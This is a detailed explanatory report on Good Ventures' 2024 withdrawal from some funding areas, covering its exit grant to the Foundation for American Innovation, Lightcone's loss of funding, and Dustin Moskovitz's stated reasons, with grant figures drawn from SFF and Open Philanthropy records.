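# Good Ventures' 2024 Withdrawal from Right-of-Center AI Policy Grantees

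## Who pays for AI safety work, and what Good Ventures announced in June 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, but did not say which. Good Ventures was and remains the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Grant records and later statements show that it stopped funding some right-of-center AI policy work, though people in the field have since disagreed about how much. The answer bears on how far the withdrawal reduced funding for AI safety work aimed at conservatives, and whether it strengthened the view that the field has a single, Democratic-leaning patron.

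AI safety policy work is research and advocacy on laws and government action meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. People in this dispute use "right-of-center" loosely for conservative organizations, libertarian-leaning ones and groups that are simply close to the Republican Party. Conservative-facing work is policy work aimed at Republican officials or conservative audiences, and an organization of any political leaning can do it.

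### The foundation and its adviser

Tuna is a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and Moskovitz co-founded the software company Asana after leaving Facebook. They launched Good Ventures in 2011, according to Carbonara's (2025) TIME profile, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*. They have since given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, which has no staff. Tuna explained the arrangement in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy. When the couple began, she said, most people advised them to follow their passions, and they found almost no help for donors with a lot of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. So they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a separate project that would research causes and suggest grants, first to them and eventually to other donors.

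That project became Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Its founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Much AI safety philanthropy comes from that movement. Open Philanthropy began supporting work on AI risk in 2015, when few other donors were interested.

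Open Philanthropy recommends a grant, and a donor, usually Good Ventures, decides whether to fund it. But Tuna chairs Open Philanthropy, and she and her husband also decide whether Good Ventures accepts its recommendations.

A grant usually begins with the staff's own research rather than an application, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's donors kept by the grantmaking platform Manifund. Some begin with open calls, such as Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which invited expressions of interest from individuals and organizations worldwide by January 25, 2026. A staff member investigates the proposal and judges whether it clears the funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar a funder requires. Ideally, an extra dollar should do roughly the same amount of good in any of Coefficient Giving's funds, and money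 should move between them if it does not, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote in the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

A colleague then has to approve the grant. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that by September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and describes several steps that managers had cut to save time. The recommendation then goes to a donor, and the grant is paid if the donor agrees.

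In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $552,500 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative think tank, for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. Good Ventures paid the grant and lists it in its grants database.

### One donor's share of the field

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd (2024) estimated that Good Ventures provided more than 50% of philanthropic AI safety funding, which excludes spending by governments and AI companies. He did not show how he reached the figure, but he had seen many of the field's budgets as a recent recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a separate grant process whose main donor has been the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Todd thought that organizations Good Ventures was willing to support often got about 80% of their money from it.

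More recent figures are similar. The November 1, 2026 version of Manifund's table lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving to AI safety in 2025, about 72% of the roughly $566 million from all listed donors. For 2026, it lists $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, about 54% of an expected total of roughly $1.85 billion.

These are the adviser's shares, and Good Ventures' own share may be smaller. Across all causes, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from other donors. If that proportion held in AI safety, Good Ventures would have supplied about 58% of the field's philanthropic money that year. Its share could well be higher, because Manifund built the $409 million from public grant listings, and as of early 2025 Open Philanthropy's public database generally left out grants that other donors had paid for.

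The expected fall in 2026 is also less certain than it looks, because it depends partly on $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. As of November 1, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalizing. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 62%. Estimates for other donors have changed too. A summer 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed $350 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, while the November version lists $200 million.

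One calculation gives Open Philanthropy a smaller share of 2024 AI safety philanthropy than Todd's "above 50%." *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Open Philanthropy published just before it became Coefficient Giving, estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an AI safety total of $450–750 million. Coefficient Giving later put its own 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million, which would be about 22–37% of that total. The two figures may well not cover the same work, and the $168 million in particular may leave out policy grants. But they are a reason to treat Todd's figure as an informed estimate rather than a measurement. Even at $168 million, Open Philanthropy's commitments were about four times the $41 million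 that SFF organized that year.

When a donor this large leaves a line of work, it affects other donors and founders as well as its grantees. A grantee dropped by a funder that supplies a twentieth of the field's money can apply elsewhere, but if the funder supplies half or more, the remaining donors have to give much more to cover the loss. Founders choosing what to work on also have good reason to look first at what the largest donor will pay for.

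### The announcement

Berger passed the news on to the effective altruism community on June 14, 2024. In its notice, Good Ventures said it generally planned to keep increasing its grantmaking in its existing focus areas but had decided to exit "a handful of sub-causes", or lines of work within larger funding areas. These made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it was not closing any whole program. By default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees immediately affected. It apologized to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

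Good Ventures attributed the decision to limits on its leaders' attention. It had added many focus areas and strategies in a couple of years as it worked toward spending down the fortune, and each took time and energy from its leaders that earlier plans had not allowed for. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, those its leaders felt "more bought in" on. Over the following days, Moskovitz gave a fuller and more personal account that emphasized his responsibility for what his grantees did.

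The notice does not mention AI, conservatives, Republicans or politics. Good Ventures did not publish a list of the sub-causes, and when a reader asked Moskovitz about specific decisions, he declined to discuss them, saying that more information would invite more argument.

The percentages don't show whether Good Ventures stopped funding conservative think tanks' work on AI. Habryka, whose exchange with Open Philanthropy is discussed below, put Good Ventures' annual giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million, which would make the 5% ceiling about $30 million. If the AI focus area was about the size of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024, the 10% ceiling allowed for exits of nearly $17 million there. The 2023 grant to FAI was about a thirtieth of that. Good Ventures could therefore have stopped funding every conservative think tank it had ever supported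 on AI and stayed far below both limits. Work it had never funded would not have counted toward either limit.

The public learned the contents of the list in pieces. Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, named a single example, and it was an area that Good Ventures was declining to enter: research on whether digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests, deserve moral consideration. In the discussion that followed, one reader listed the exits they knew of:

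- digital minds
- wild animal welfare, including harms that people cause
- the welfare of all invertebrates, farmed shrimp among them
- gene editing, though the reader was unsure whether this extended to uses such as malaria control

The same reader thought the list was nearly complete for animals but knew much less about the other areas. Habryka added the rationality community, a network around the forum LessWrong that overlaps with effective altruism and AI safety. None of these early lists included right-of-center policy work.

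That item appeared in December 2024, when Todd listed the categories that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding and warned that the categories were his own. The first was "many Republican-leaning think tanks", with FAI as the example. He also listed the rationality community, outreach to high school students, and what he called "post-alignment" causes, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive economic growth. He did not say how he knew, or how many think tanks he had in mind. His work for SFF had put him in a position to hear from organizations looking for replacement money, so the list is worth taking seriously as a report of what grantees were experiencing, though it is a secondhand account of Good Ventures' policy.

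### What changed between the two bodies

Good Ventures wrote that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and Berger's message was consistent with this. He apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for his organization's part in failing to anticipate it. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would now hold grants to a higher bar if they were likely to draw on Good Ventures' limited attention, and that program staff would face more constraints on what they could fund. He also called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes, which includes AI safety.

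The higher bar changed how staff chose grants. They had previously compared grants by expected good per dollar. Now, before recommending a grant, they also had to guess how much it might take up Tuna and Moskovitz's time and worry them. The shift had begun somewhat earlier. Some months before the announcement, Berger had written that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input.

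By the end of 2024, people disagreed about how much had changed. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, had posted clarifications about its grantmaking in *lukeprog's quick takes*, and the argument continued in the replies. His main critic there was Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, and whose own funding had suffered. Habryka proposed dropping the phrase "OP is funding X". He wrote that it used to mean Open Philanthropy had referred a grant to Good Ventures, which almost never turned one down, so nobody needed to ask which of the two had decided. Now, he argued, this was what applicants most needed to know, and the phrase hid it. Muehlhauser agreed about the wording and said his team was already changing its own.

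Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still accounted for 95% or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, particularly for his own team. A few months later, Open Philanthropy reported that other donors had supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, which supports Muehlhauser. But Habryka's estimate was meant to exclude grants that those donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice. Either way, an applicant whom Good Ventures would not support had lost access to most of the money behind Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

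Habryka also said that staff may consider whether any donor is likely to pay before they decide to evaluate a proposal. When they do, a limit on what Good Ventures will fund can't be traced through rejected recommendations, because nobody investigates the proposal. Grant databases would show only that no grant was made.

In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that it was increasingly wrong to picture a single funder making decisions from the top, and that the organization's allocation of grants across causes reflected its leaders' unconstrained views less than before. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was telling prospective donors that it sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, giving some conservative groups as an example.

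### Timeline

- June 2023: Open Philanthropy recommends, and Good Ventures funds, a $552,500 grant to FAI.
- June 14, 2024: Berger shares Good Ventures' announcement that it will exit "a handful of sub-causes".
- July 2024: FAI receives $423,500 as an exit grant, a last payment that gives an organization time to replace a departing funder, as recorded in Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024).
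- December 21, 2024: Todd lists Republican-leaning think tanks among the work that Good Ventures has stopped funding.
- March 6, 2025: Open Philanthropy reports that other donors supplied about 15% of its 2024 funds.
- October 1, 2025: Open Philanthropy announces that Good Ventures will consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants, case by case.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
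- January 25, 2026: Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals reaches its deadline.
- April 22, 2026: Applications close for the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which Moskovitz joins Tallinn as a second funder.
- August 23, 2026: Applications close for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant process from Habryka's organization, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among its funders.
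- September 30, 2026: SFF publishes its main-round recommendations, which after revision come to $63.13 million, $29.03 million of it from Moskovitz.

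## The Foundation for American Innovation: a conservative think tank gets a final grant

Todd named only one of the "many Republican-leaning think tanks" he believed Good Ventures had dropped, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI is a conservative policy organization that specializes in technology. It was formerly called the Lincoln Network, a name that still appears in grant records. The Hewlett Foundation, which gave it $300,000 in March 2022, described its work as bridging the gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. Much of that work had nothing to do with AI. Hewlett's grant supported research and outreach on the capacity of Congress, including its committees' access to scientific expertise and the state of its information technology.

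FAI launched its AI policy program in April 2023. The economist Samuel Hammond leads the program, which FAI renamed Super Intelligence Policy in November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond defined super intelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways and may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. He wrote that leading AI systems struggled with basic arithmetic when the program began but could now make major mathematical discoveries in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars. He argued that the prospect of such systems automating their own research had become an urgent question of "national readiness". Many AI safety donors also worry about AI that builds better AI, and the language of readiness suits officials who think first about national security.

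FAI also has a link to the Trump administration. Dean W. Ball, one of its senior fellows, is a former senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *Dean W. Ball* (2025), a profile on the website of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. He held the post during President Trump's second term. One fellow's career is weak evidence of influence, but a donor who wants Republican officials to hear arguments about AI risk would value such a connection. Good Ventures awarded FAI its exit grant four months before Trump won the 2024 election.

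### Two grants, thirteen months apart

The first grant, $552,500 for AI safety policy, came in June 2023, when the AI program was two months old. Open Philanthropy listed it under potential risks from advanced AI. The exit grant of July 2024 added $423,500, for a total of $976,000. It had the same stated purpose and focus area, but Open Philanthropy also said the money would give FAI operational support.

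Neither entry gives the period its grant was meant to cover. If FAI spent the first grant evenly over the thirteen months before the second, it used about $42,500 a month. At that pace, the exit grant would have lasted about ten months, until roughly May 2025, giving FAI most of a year to find another donor.

These entries show that Good Ventures stopped funding FAI and made a final payment to soften the loss. The timing fits the June announcement, which came about a month before the award. But Good Ventures gave no reason in its grants database. The label "exit grant" could reflect a rule against conservative groups, an objection to something FAI in particular had done, or a decision that a small think tank took up too much of the foundation's attention. It could also reflect an ordinary judgment that the project no longer met the foundation's standard for funding, although the timing makes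 that less likely.

The exit grant is some evidence that Good Ventures had not come to see FAI's AI work as harmful. If it had, it would have had little reason to fund more of the same work at about three-quarters of the original amount. The grant fits better with Good Ventures' statement that its exits did not reflect the value of grantees' work. But funders often make a last payment out of fairness to staff who have planned around their money, so the grant is weak evidence of how highly Good Ventures rated the program.

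### How Todd may have known

The political link appears in Todd's list but not in the grant records. He published the list five months after the exit grant, and his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had involved FAI. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names him as a recommender, SFF's term for a grant evaluator, in a round held in the second half of 2024 in which FAI applied. He sat on the six-member Main Track panel, which accounted for $388,000 of the $518,000 that FAI received.

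So Todd was probably reading about FAI's finances within months of the exit, when FAI had every reason to tell evaluators about the income it was losing. He is therefore a good source for the fact that Good Ventures had left, but a weaker one for its reason. If his information came from FAI, his description of the category is an applicant's understanding of a funder's decision, passed on by an evaluator. Good Ventures may have explained its decision to FAI when it gave notice, in which case the description may be accurate. Todd may also have seen one or more conservative groups lose their funding and worked out the category himself.

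The phrase "Republican-leaning" also doesn't specify what Good Ventures objected to. FAI is a conservative organization with many programs, and a donor to its AI work lends some support to the others. A foundation could be comfortable with conservative arguments for AI safety and still not want to be held responsible for everything else a conservative think tank publishes. Open Philanthropy's later account of the limits is relevant here, but FAI's grant records aren't enough to determine what the objection was.

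### The money that followed

Jaan Tallinn had started supporting FAI before Good Ventures left. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $189,000 from him in general support. That award can't count as replacement money, since FAI had received its first Good Ventures grant only months earlier, but his later awards can, at least in part. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms a figure of $777,000 for 2025, and the fund also lists a 2026 award that Tallinn shared with Dustin Moskovitz.

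| Award | Donor | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Good Ventures | $552,500 | Before the exit |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF | $189,000 | Before the exit |
| July 2024 | Good Ventures | $423,500 | Exit grant |
| Second half of 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $518,000 | After the exit |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | $777,000 | After the exit |
| 2026 | Tallinn, through SFF | $254,000 | After the exit |
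| 2026 | Moskovitz, through SFF | $785,000 | After the exit |

Tallinn's 2025 award alone was slightly larger than the $741,500 that he and Good Ventures had together given FAI in 2023. Only part of his later giving counts as replacement, because he was already a donor. If he had repeated his 2023 award in each of the next two rounds, FAI would have received $378,000 from him. It received $1,295,000, or $917,000 more. If Good Ventures would otherwise have kept giving about $510,000 a year, its departure cost FAI roughly $300,000 by the end of 2025 and $800,000 by the end of 2026. Tallinn's increase was enough to cover either amount.

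But the exit may not be why he increased his support. SFF's rounds were growing quickly. Its process recommended $9.16 million in the second half of 2023, excluding a parallel program called Lightspeed Grants, then $19.01 million in 2024 and $34.33 million in 2025. FAI's share of those totals changed little, from 2.1% to 2.7% and then 2.3%. At a constant 2.1%, it would have received about $1.1 million over the 2024 and 2025 rounds, which leaves only about $195,000 that could be a response to the exit.

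The reason makes no difference to FAI's payroll. It matters more for other conservative groups, because a group that lost its main funder in a year when SFF had no extra money to distribute could have fared much worse.

SFF's method allows for a deliberate response to the exit. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and the donor decides how far to defer to each recommender. A computer program turns these estimates into proposed grants, which the recommenders discuss and revise before the donor makes any final adjustments. When an applicant loses a large grant, an additional dollar usually does more good, because it may help keep a researcher the organization would otherwise have to let go. A recommender who knew about the exit would therefore have had reason to propose more for FAI in 2024. SFF lets recommenders decide whether to share their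 estimates, and the published totals don't show whether any of them reasoned this way.

SFF's awards are for general support, so FAI may spend them on any of its programs, whereas Good Ventures' first grant was for AI safety policy. The awards to FAI were also unconditional. More than a quarter of SFF's 2025 total was in matching pledges, which pay out only when a group raises money elsewhere, but none of FAI's award was.

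However, FAI has to compete again in each round, and the panel's membership changes. Its support in 2025 also seems to have come from fewer people. SFF calculates what a simulated recommender with the average of everyone's views would give. That recommender would have given FAI $64,000 in 2024 but only $21,000 in 2025, even though the total it allocated had doubled. Nearly half of FAI's 2025 award came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, one of two specialized panels, compared with about an eighth the year before. The process favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, which helps an organization that divides opinion while its supporters remain on the panel.

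### Moskovitz's money in 2026

In 2026, most of FAI's SFF award came from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two people behind Good Ventures, which had stopped funding FAI. SFF lists the donors as "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" and the amounts as $254,000 and $785,000, so going by the order of the names, Moskovitz gave $785,000. That is about three-quarters of the award and more than either grant Good Ventures made to FAI in 2023 and 2024.

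FAI may not have known that it was applying to Moskovitz, since SFF's application page for the round named Tallinn as the funder. The award also does not show that Moskovitz chose FAI himself. If the round worked like earlier ones, he set how much weight to give each recommender and then had a chance to adjust the results. He at least let the award stand, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting personal objection to FAI.

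SFF credits the money to Moskovitz by name and does not mention Good Ventures. He made at least one other large AI safety gift that year, which the recipient credited in the same way. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that he gave $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group with long-standing ties to the rationality community. These gifts show what Moskovitz was willing to fund through other channels, but not that Good Ventures had resumed funding FAI on the advice of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

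Moskovitz's contribution also raised FAI's income by less than its full amount, because Tallinn gave FAI $523,000 less than in 2025. The combined award rose by only $262,000. Tallinn gave about $34.1 million in the main 2026 round, almost the same as his total the year before, but FAI's share of it fell from 2.3% to 0.7%. SFF's process most likely split the cost of grants that both men were willing to support, which freed some of Tallinn's money for other groups. If so, two-thirds of Moskovitz's contribution replaced money that Tallinn would otherwise have given FAI.

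### How much of FAI's income was at stake

Other foundations were funding FAI's work outside AI, sometimes on a larger scale than Good Ventures. The Packard Foundation's grants database lists a two-year, $1.7 million grant in 2025 for a project on the future of the federal government. That is $850,000 a year, compared with the roughly $510,000 a year of Good Ventures money that FAI appears to have been spending. Hewlett's 2022 grant came to $150,000 a year, also for two years. Hewlett has given FAI further general support for its work on Congress, as well as money for *The Realignment*, FAI's podcast about changes in American politics.

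These grants are only part of FAI's budget, but they show that Good Ventures was one of several institutional donors and that its departure was unlikely to threaten the organization itself. The timing was less comfortable than the totals suggest, because Hewlett's two-year grant from 2022 ended in March 2024, four months before Good Ventures' exit, and Packard's didn't arrive until the following year.

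The AI program was more exposed, because neither Packard nor Hewlett gave its money for AI safety, and FAI could not simply have moved Packard's money to pay AI researchers. In 2023 Good Ventures had supplied about three-quarters of what FAI received from Good Ventures and SFF combined, and its grant was the only one of the two reserved for AI safety policy. The program survived, and by November 2026 it was presenting a dedicated superintelligence team. But the withdrawal may have limited FAI's growth. If Good Ventures had kept giving at its earlier pace on top of Tallinn's $777,000, the two would have given FAI nearly $1.3 million in 2025.

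### Looking for a second case

Todd described more than one case, and FAI is a single example. A second case as clear as this one would need both an AI policy grant to a right-of-center organization and a later exit grant or other sign that Good Ventures had stopped funding it. A conservative grantee that kept its funding through 2024 would be just as informative, since it would count against a general rule of withdrawal.

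SFF's 2026 list includes another conservative think tank, the Institute for Family Studies, which focuses on marriage and family life. It was to receive $295,000 in general support, all from Tallinn. Moskovitz was also absent from dozens of other awards in the round, including those to the AI evaluation group METR and the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and he did contribute to FAI, the think tank that Good Ventures had dropped. His absence from the institute's award therefore doesn't show that he was still avoiding conservative groups. The award is evidence that Tallinn would support more than one conservative organization, but not that Good Ventures had ever funded the institute.

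For now, the evidence for "many" is Todd's statement and the adviser's later remark to prospective donors that Good Ventures had passed over some conservative groups. That remark could refer to new applicants as well as former grantees. A conservative group that Good Ventures turned away before its first grant would not have had the roughly ten months of support that FAI received while it looked for other donors.

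## Lightcone and the rationality community: funding lost by association

FAI's grant records don't show whether Good Ventures was avoiding conservative politics or something else. The case of Lightcone Infrastructure helps distinguish the two, because Lightcone lost Good Ventures' support in the same period but is not a conservative organization. Lightcone, Habryka's nonprofit, provides much of the rationality community's shared infrastructure, and he has publicly described the loss at length. Moskovitz replied to him in the forum discussion of the June 2024 announcement, giving his fullest explanation of the exits.

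### What Lightcone does and how it lost its funding

Lightcone runs LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers publish their work, and the more specialized AI Alignment Forum. It also bought a hotel property in downtown Berkeley for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it and opened it as Lighthaven, a 30,000-square-foot campus for conferences, fellowships and visiting researchers. Outside groups pay to hold events there. In 2024 the campus brought in about $1.8 million and cost $2.6 million in upkeep and interest.

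Open Philanthropy was once among Lightcone's three largest funders. Its September 2022 support was $4.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an unofficial copy of its grant records. For the next award, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years, according to its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*. Of that, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did, the first it received, and came the year before Good Ventures' announcement.

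Habryka's account of that first cut does not suggest a political motive, and staff may simply have judged the projects they dropped not worth funding. He wrote that Open Philanthropy spent about six months on his request, then told him without warning that it would fund only LessWrong. It had not yet asked what his other projects would cost. Those included Lightspeed Grants and the software behind SFF, both meant to help other donors give money away. He had the strong impression that staff considered this work a waste of time.

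The second cut is harder to explain that way because it affected LessWrong. In a fundraising appeal that closed in January 2025, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone. He added that, as far as he knew, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth supporting.

He also published results from a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work in its priority areas what had helped them get there. Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how much good it expected each person to do, then estimated what each program had spent per unit of impact. SPARC, a summer program for mathematically talented teenagers, ranked first at $9, followed by LessWrong at $46 and the careers service 80,000 Hours at $88. SPARC and LessWrong both later lost access to Good Ventures' money. The survey was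 only one input to grant decisions, and it predates Lighthaven, so it doesn't cover the venue. But the results make it unlikely that Good Ventures dropped LessWrong for poor value.

Lightcone had already lost another of its main funders, the FTX Future Fund, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and it had to return about half of what the fund had given it. Its annual spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million. When Habryka made his appeal, Lightcone had roughly $200,000 in the bank and was seeking $3 million for the coming year. It raised a little over $2.1 million, enough to avoid closing or making very deep cuts. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows that a later drive raised about $1.46 million toward a $2 million goal.

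### The blacklist claim

Habryka argued that the announcement misdescribed the policy. If a donor leaves a cause, a group that works on several causes can still get money for the others. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had instead blacklisted "ill-defined broad associations and affiliations", and that a group with the wrong ones could get no money, however cost-effective its other work. He said he knew this was true of Lightcone, SPARC and its European counterpart ESPR, and groups building the AI safety and rationality communities in the Czech Republic.

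The areas he knew to be on the list were:

- anything to do with the rationality community
- the moral relevance of digital minds
- wild animal and invertebrate welfare
- human genetic engineering and reproductive technology
- "anything that is politically right-leaning"

He guessed that grants were also mostly impossible in some areas where Open Philanthropy had never had an active program, including "macrostrategy" (research on humanity's long-term prospects) and most broad public communication about AI, unless it matched Open Philanthropy's goals very closely.

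His evidence is strongest for Lightcone, since he had received an email about its case. For the general rule, he relied on several unnamed Open Philanthropy employees. He said they confirmed that any work in a listed area generally ruled a group out, with occasional exceptions if the area was only a small fraction of its work. He had also heard from other unnamed organizations that Open Philanthropy had hinted they could lose all their funding by entering one of the areas.

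Habryka reported that the employees had confirmed how the exclusions worked, but he did not say that they had gone through the list with him item by item. At least one reader had not known about the right-leaning entry and asked for examples of work that had lost funding. Habryka had claimed elsewhere that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work "even slightly right of center", which others disputed. That comment was circulating by early November 2024, more than six weeks before Todd published his list, so Todd was not the first to raise the subject in public.

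Moskovitz confirmed part of the blacklist claim. When Habryka told him the policy looked more like a blacklist than a shorter list of priorities, he replied that "broad strokes" had been necessary in practice. He and his advisers had first tried to be more selective, but he found that he could not predict well enough, when making a grant, whether he would later regret it. Habryka took this as an acknowledgment that the policy was a kind of blacklist, and said the announcement should have made that clearer.

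The exchange was about the rationality community, so it doesn't establish that Good Ventures excluded conservative work in the same way. If Good Ventures did, the exclusion would have affected far more than a few think tanks. A nonpartisan AI policy group could have risked its whole budget by starting a small program for Republican congressional staff, so its managers would have had good reason not to try.

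### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, and some copies of the discussion now show his comments as anonymous. Several of the comments used here appear under his name in a surviving copy of his profile, and context or other participants' later quotations identify the rest as his.

Moskovitz first wrote that every cause took some of his time and energy, and that this was harder to bear when he lacked conviction. He gave the example of insect welfare. Someone might yet persuade him that it deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs, he thought, but years of thinking about it hadn't convinced him, and he would rather leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it. He had not foreseen how such cases would add up as Good Ventures expanded. He deferred to his advisers for a long time, "until it became too much".

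He was willing to accept some distress for work in which he had conviction, and gave the example of his anxiety about retribution for his national political work. He withdrew from areas where he had low conviction and saw what he called the "highest pain potential".

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money supported. He wrote that he couldn't know every grantee, and that he could not separate himself from what they did, "reputationally or otherwise". He no longer wanted to wake up and find that he had paid for a platform for somebody he personally loathed. Good Ventures had acknowledged in its announcement that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities for impact. Moskovitz was blunter, saying he didn't want to be responsible for the rationality community anymore, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

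Moskovitz's complaint about the community itself was about decoupling, its members' term for judging a claim separately from the person who makes it and from that person's other views. He thought this habit had turned into "a kind of purity test", and that the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one true contrarian view. He wrote that rationalists who wanted a free hand with money should find funders who believed in running a community this way. He still felt distant from the wider movement in March 2025, when he described the effective altruism community as "often specifically alien to me and my values" in a reply in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a forum thread.

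Habryka objected that decoupling does not mean giving everyone respect, and that the rationality community is highly selective about whom it trusts. He asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy do so. Moskovitz answered that he lacked the time to judge it himself and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough.

Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed most deeply about what it means to provide a platform. Habryka wrote that he had found many people on LessWrong despicable, but that his job was to let readers reach their own conclusions. He said any forum or institution that works well will host people its creators can't stand, and added that donors are also responsible for the consequences of withholding money from such places. Moskovitz did not dispute that Habryka was acting on his values, but said that he was only trying to get back to living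 by his own.

Habryka's argument is a good defense of open forums, but it doesn't follow that any particular donor must fund one. The argument is stronger against excluding a whole community, because many of the people who lost funding had no say over who spoke at other groups' events. Moskovitz replied that he had tried to separate the cases and failed.

### The argument over reputation

Early in the discussion, Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong views about work that might hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in ways that might harm them more generally. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, though he thought the harm fell on the whole movement. He later withdrew the answer because readers had taken it as an admission that he cared mainly about public relations.

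He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a framing. Controversial grants also caused stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, and he had less of these to spare than money. He wanted more donors partly to share the work of making and defending decisions.

Moskovitz also did not think he could solve the problem by putting someone else in charge of the money. He had once proposed an endowment for an independent grantmaker, so that Good Ventures could say it did not choose the grants. His advisers told him critics would not accept that, and he came to agree. As evidence he cited the anger he and Tuna faced in San Francisco over Chesa Boudin, the city's progressive former district attorney. In 2019 they had funded unrelated work by a group that supported Boudin in later years. Moskovitz had not voted for him. This association was with the left, so his concern about being blamed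 for other people's politics was not limited to conservatives.

The funding decisions also affected people beyond those who lost grants. Habryka said the decisions had made Open Philanthropy's staff more cautious. Because he didn't work in the office, Moskovitz accepted that Habryka knew the staff's feelings better than he did. He conceded that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions, but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

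Habryka offered an explanation for that effect in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode that Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton released in April 2025. He said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly constrained what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, even a good project had to have obviously low reputational risk, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, staff would have turned away some projects that Moskovitz would have accepted, and no one, including Moskovitz, could easily tell which ones.

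The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided and said that Habryka was unhappy about this too. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

Listeners argued over whether Habryka had been fair. One collected Moskovitz's remarks about energy, responsibility and political influence, and said that reducing them to reputation left out a good deal, mostly in ways that made Moskovitz look bad. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings while confirming the broad picture. Habryka is not a neutral witness, because he had lost a major funder and told listeners that he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world was negative, even setting aside the limits from Good Ventures. But Moskovitz himself supported Habryka's account of a chilling effect. Habryka's claim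 that the motive was reputation is less secure, because Moskovitz repeatedly rejected it and gave specific reasons.

### Manifest, and whether the objection was to racism

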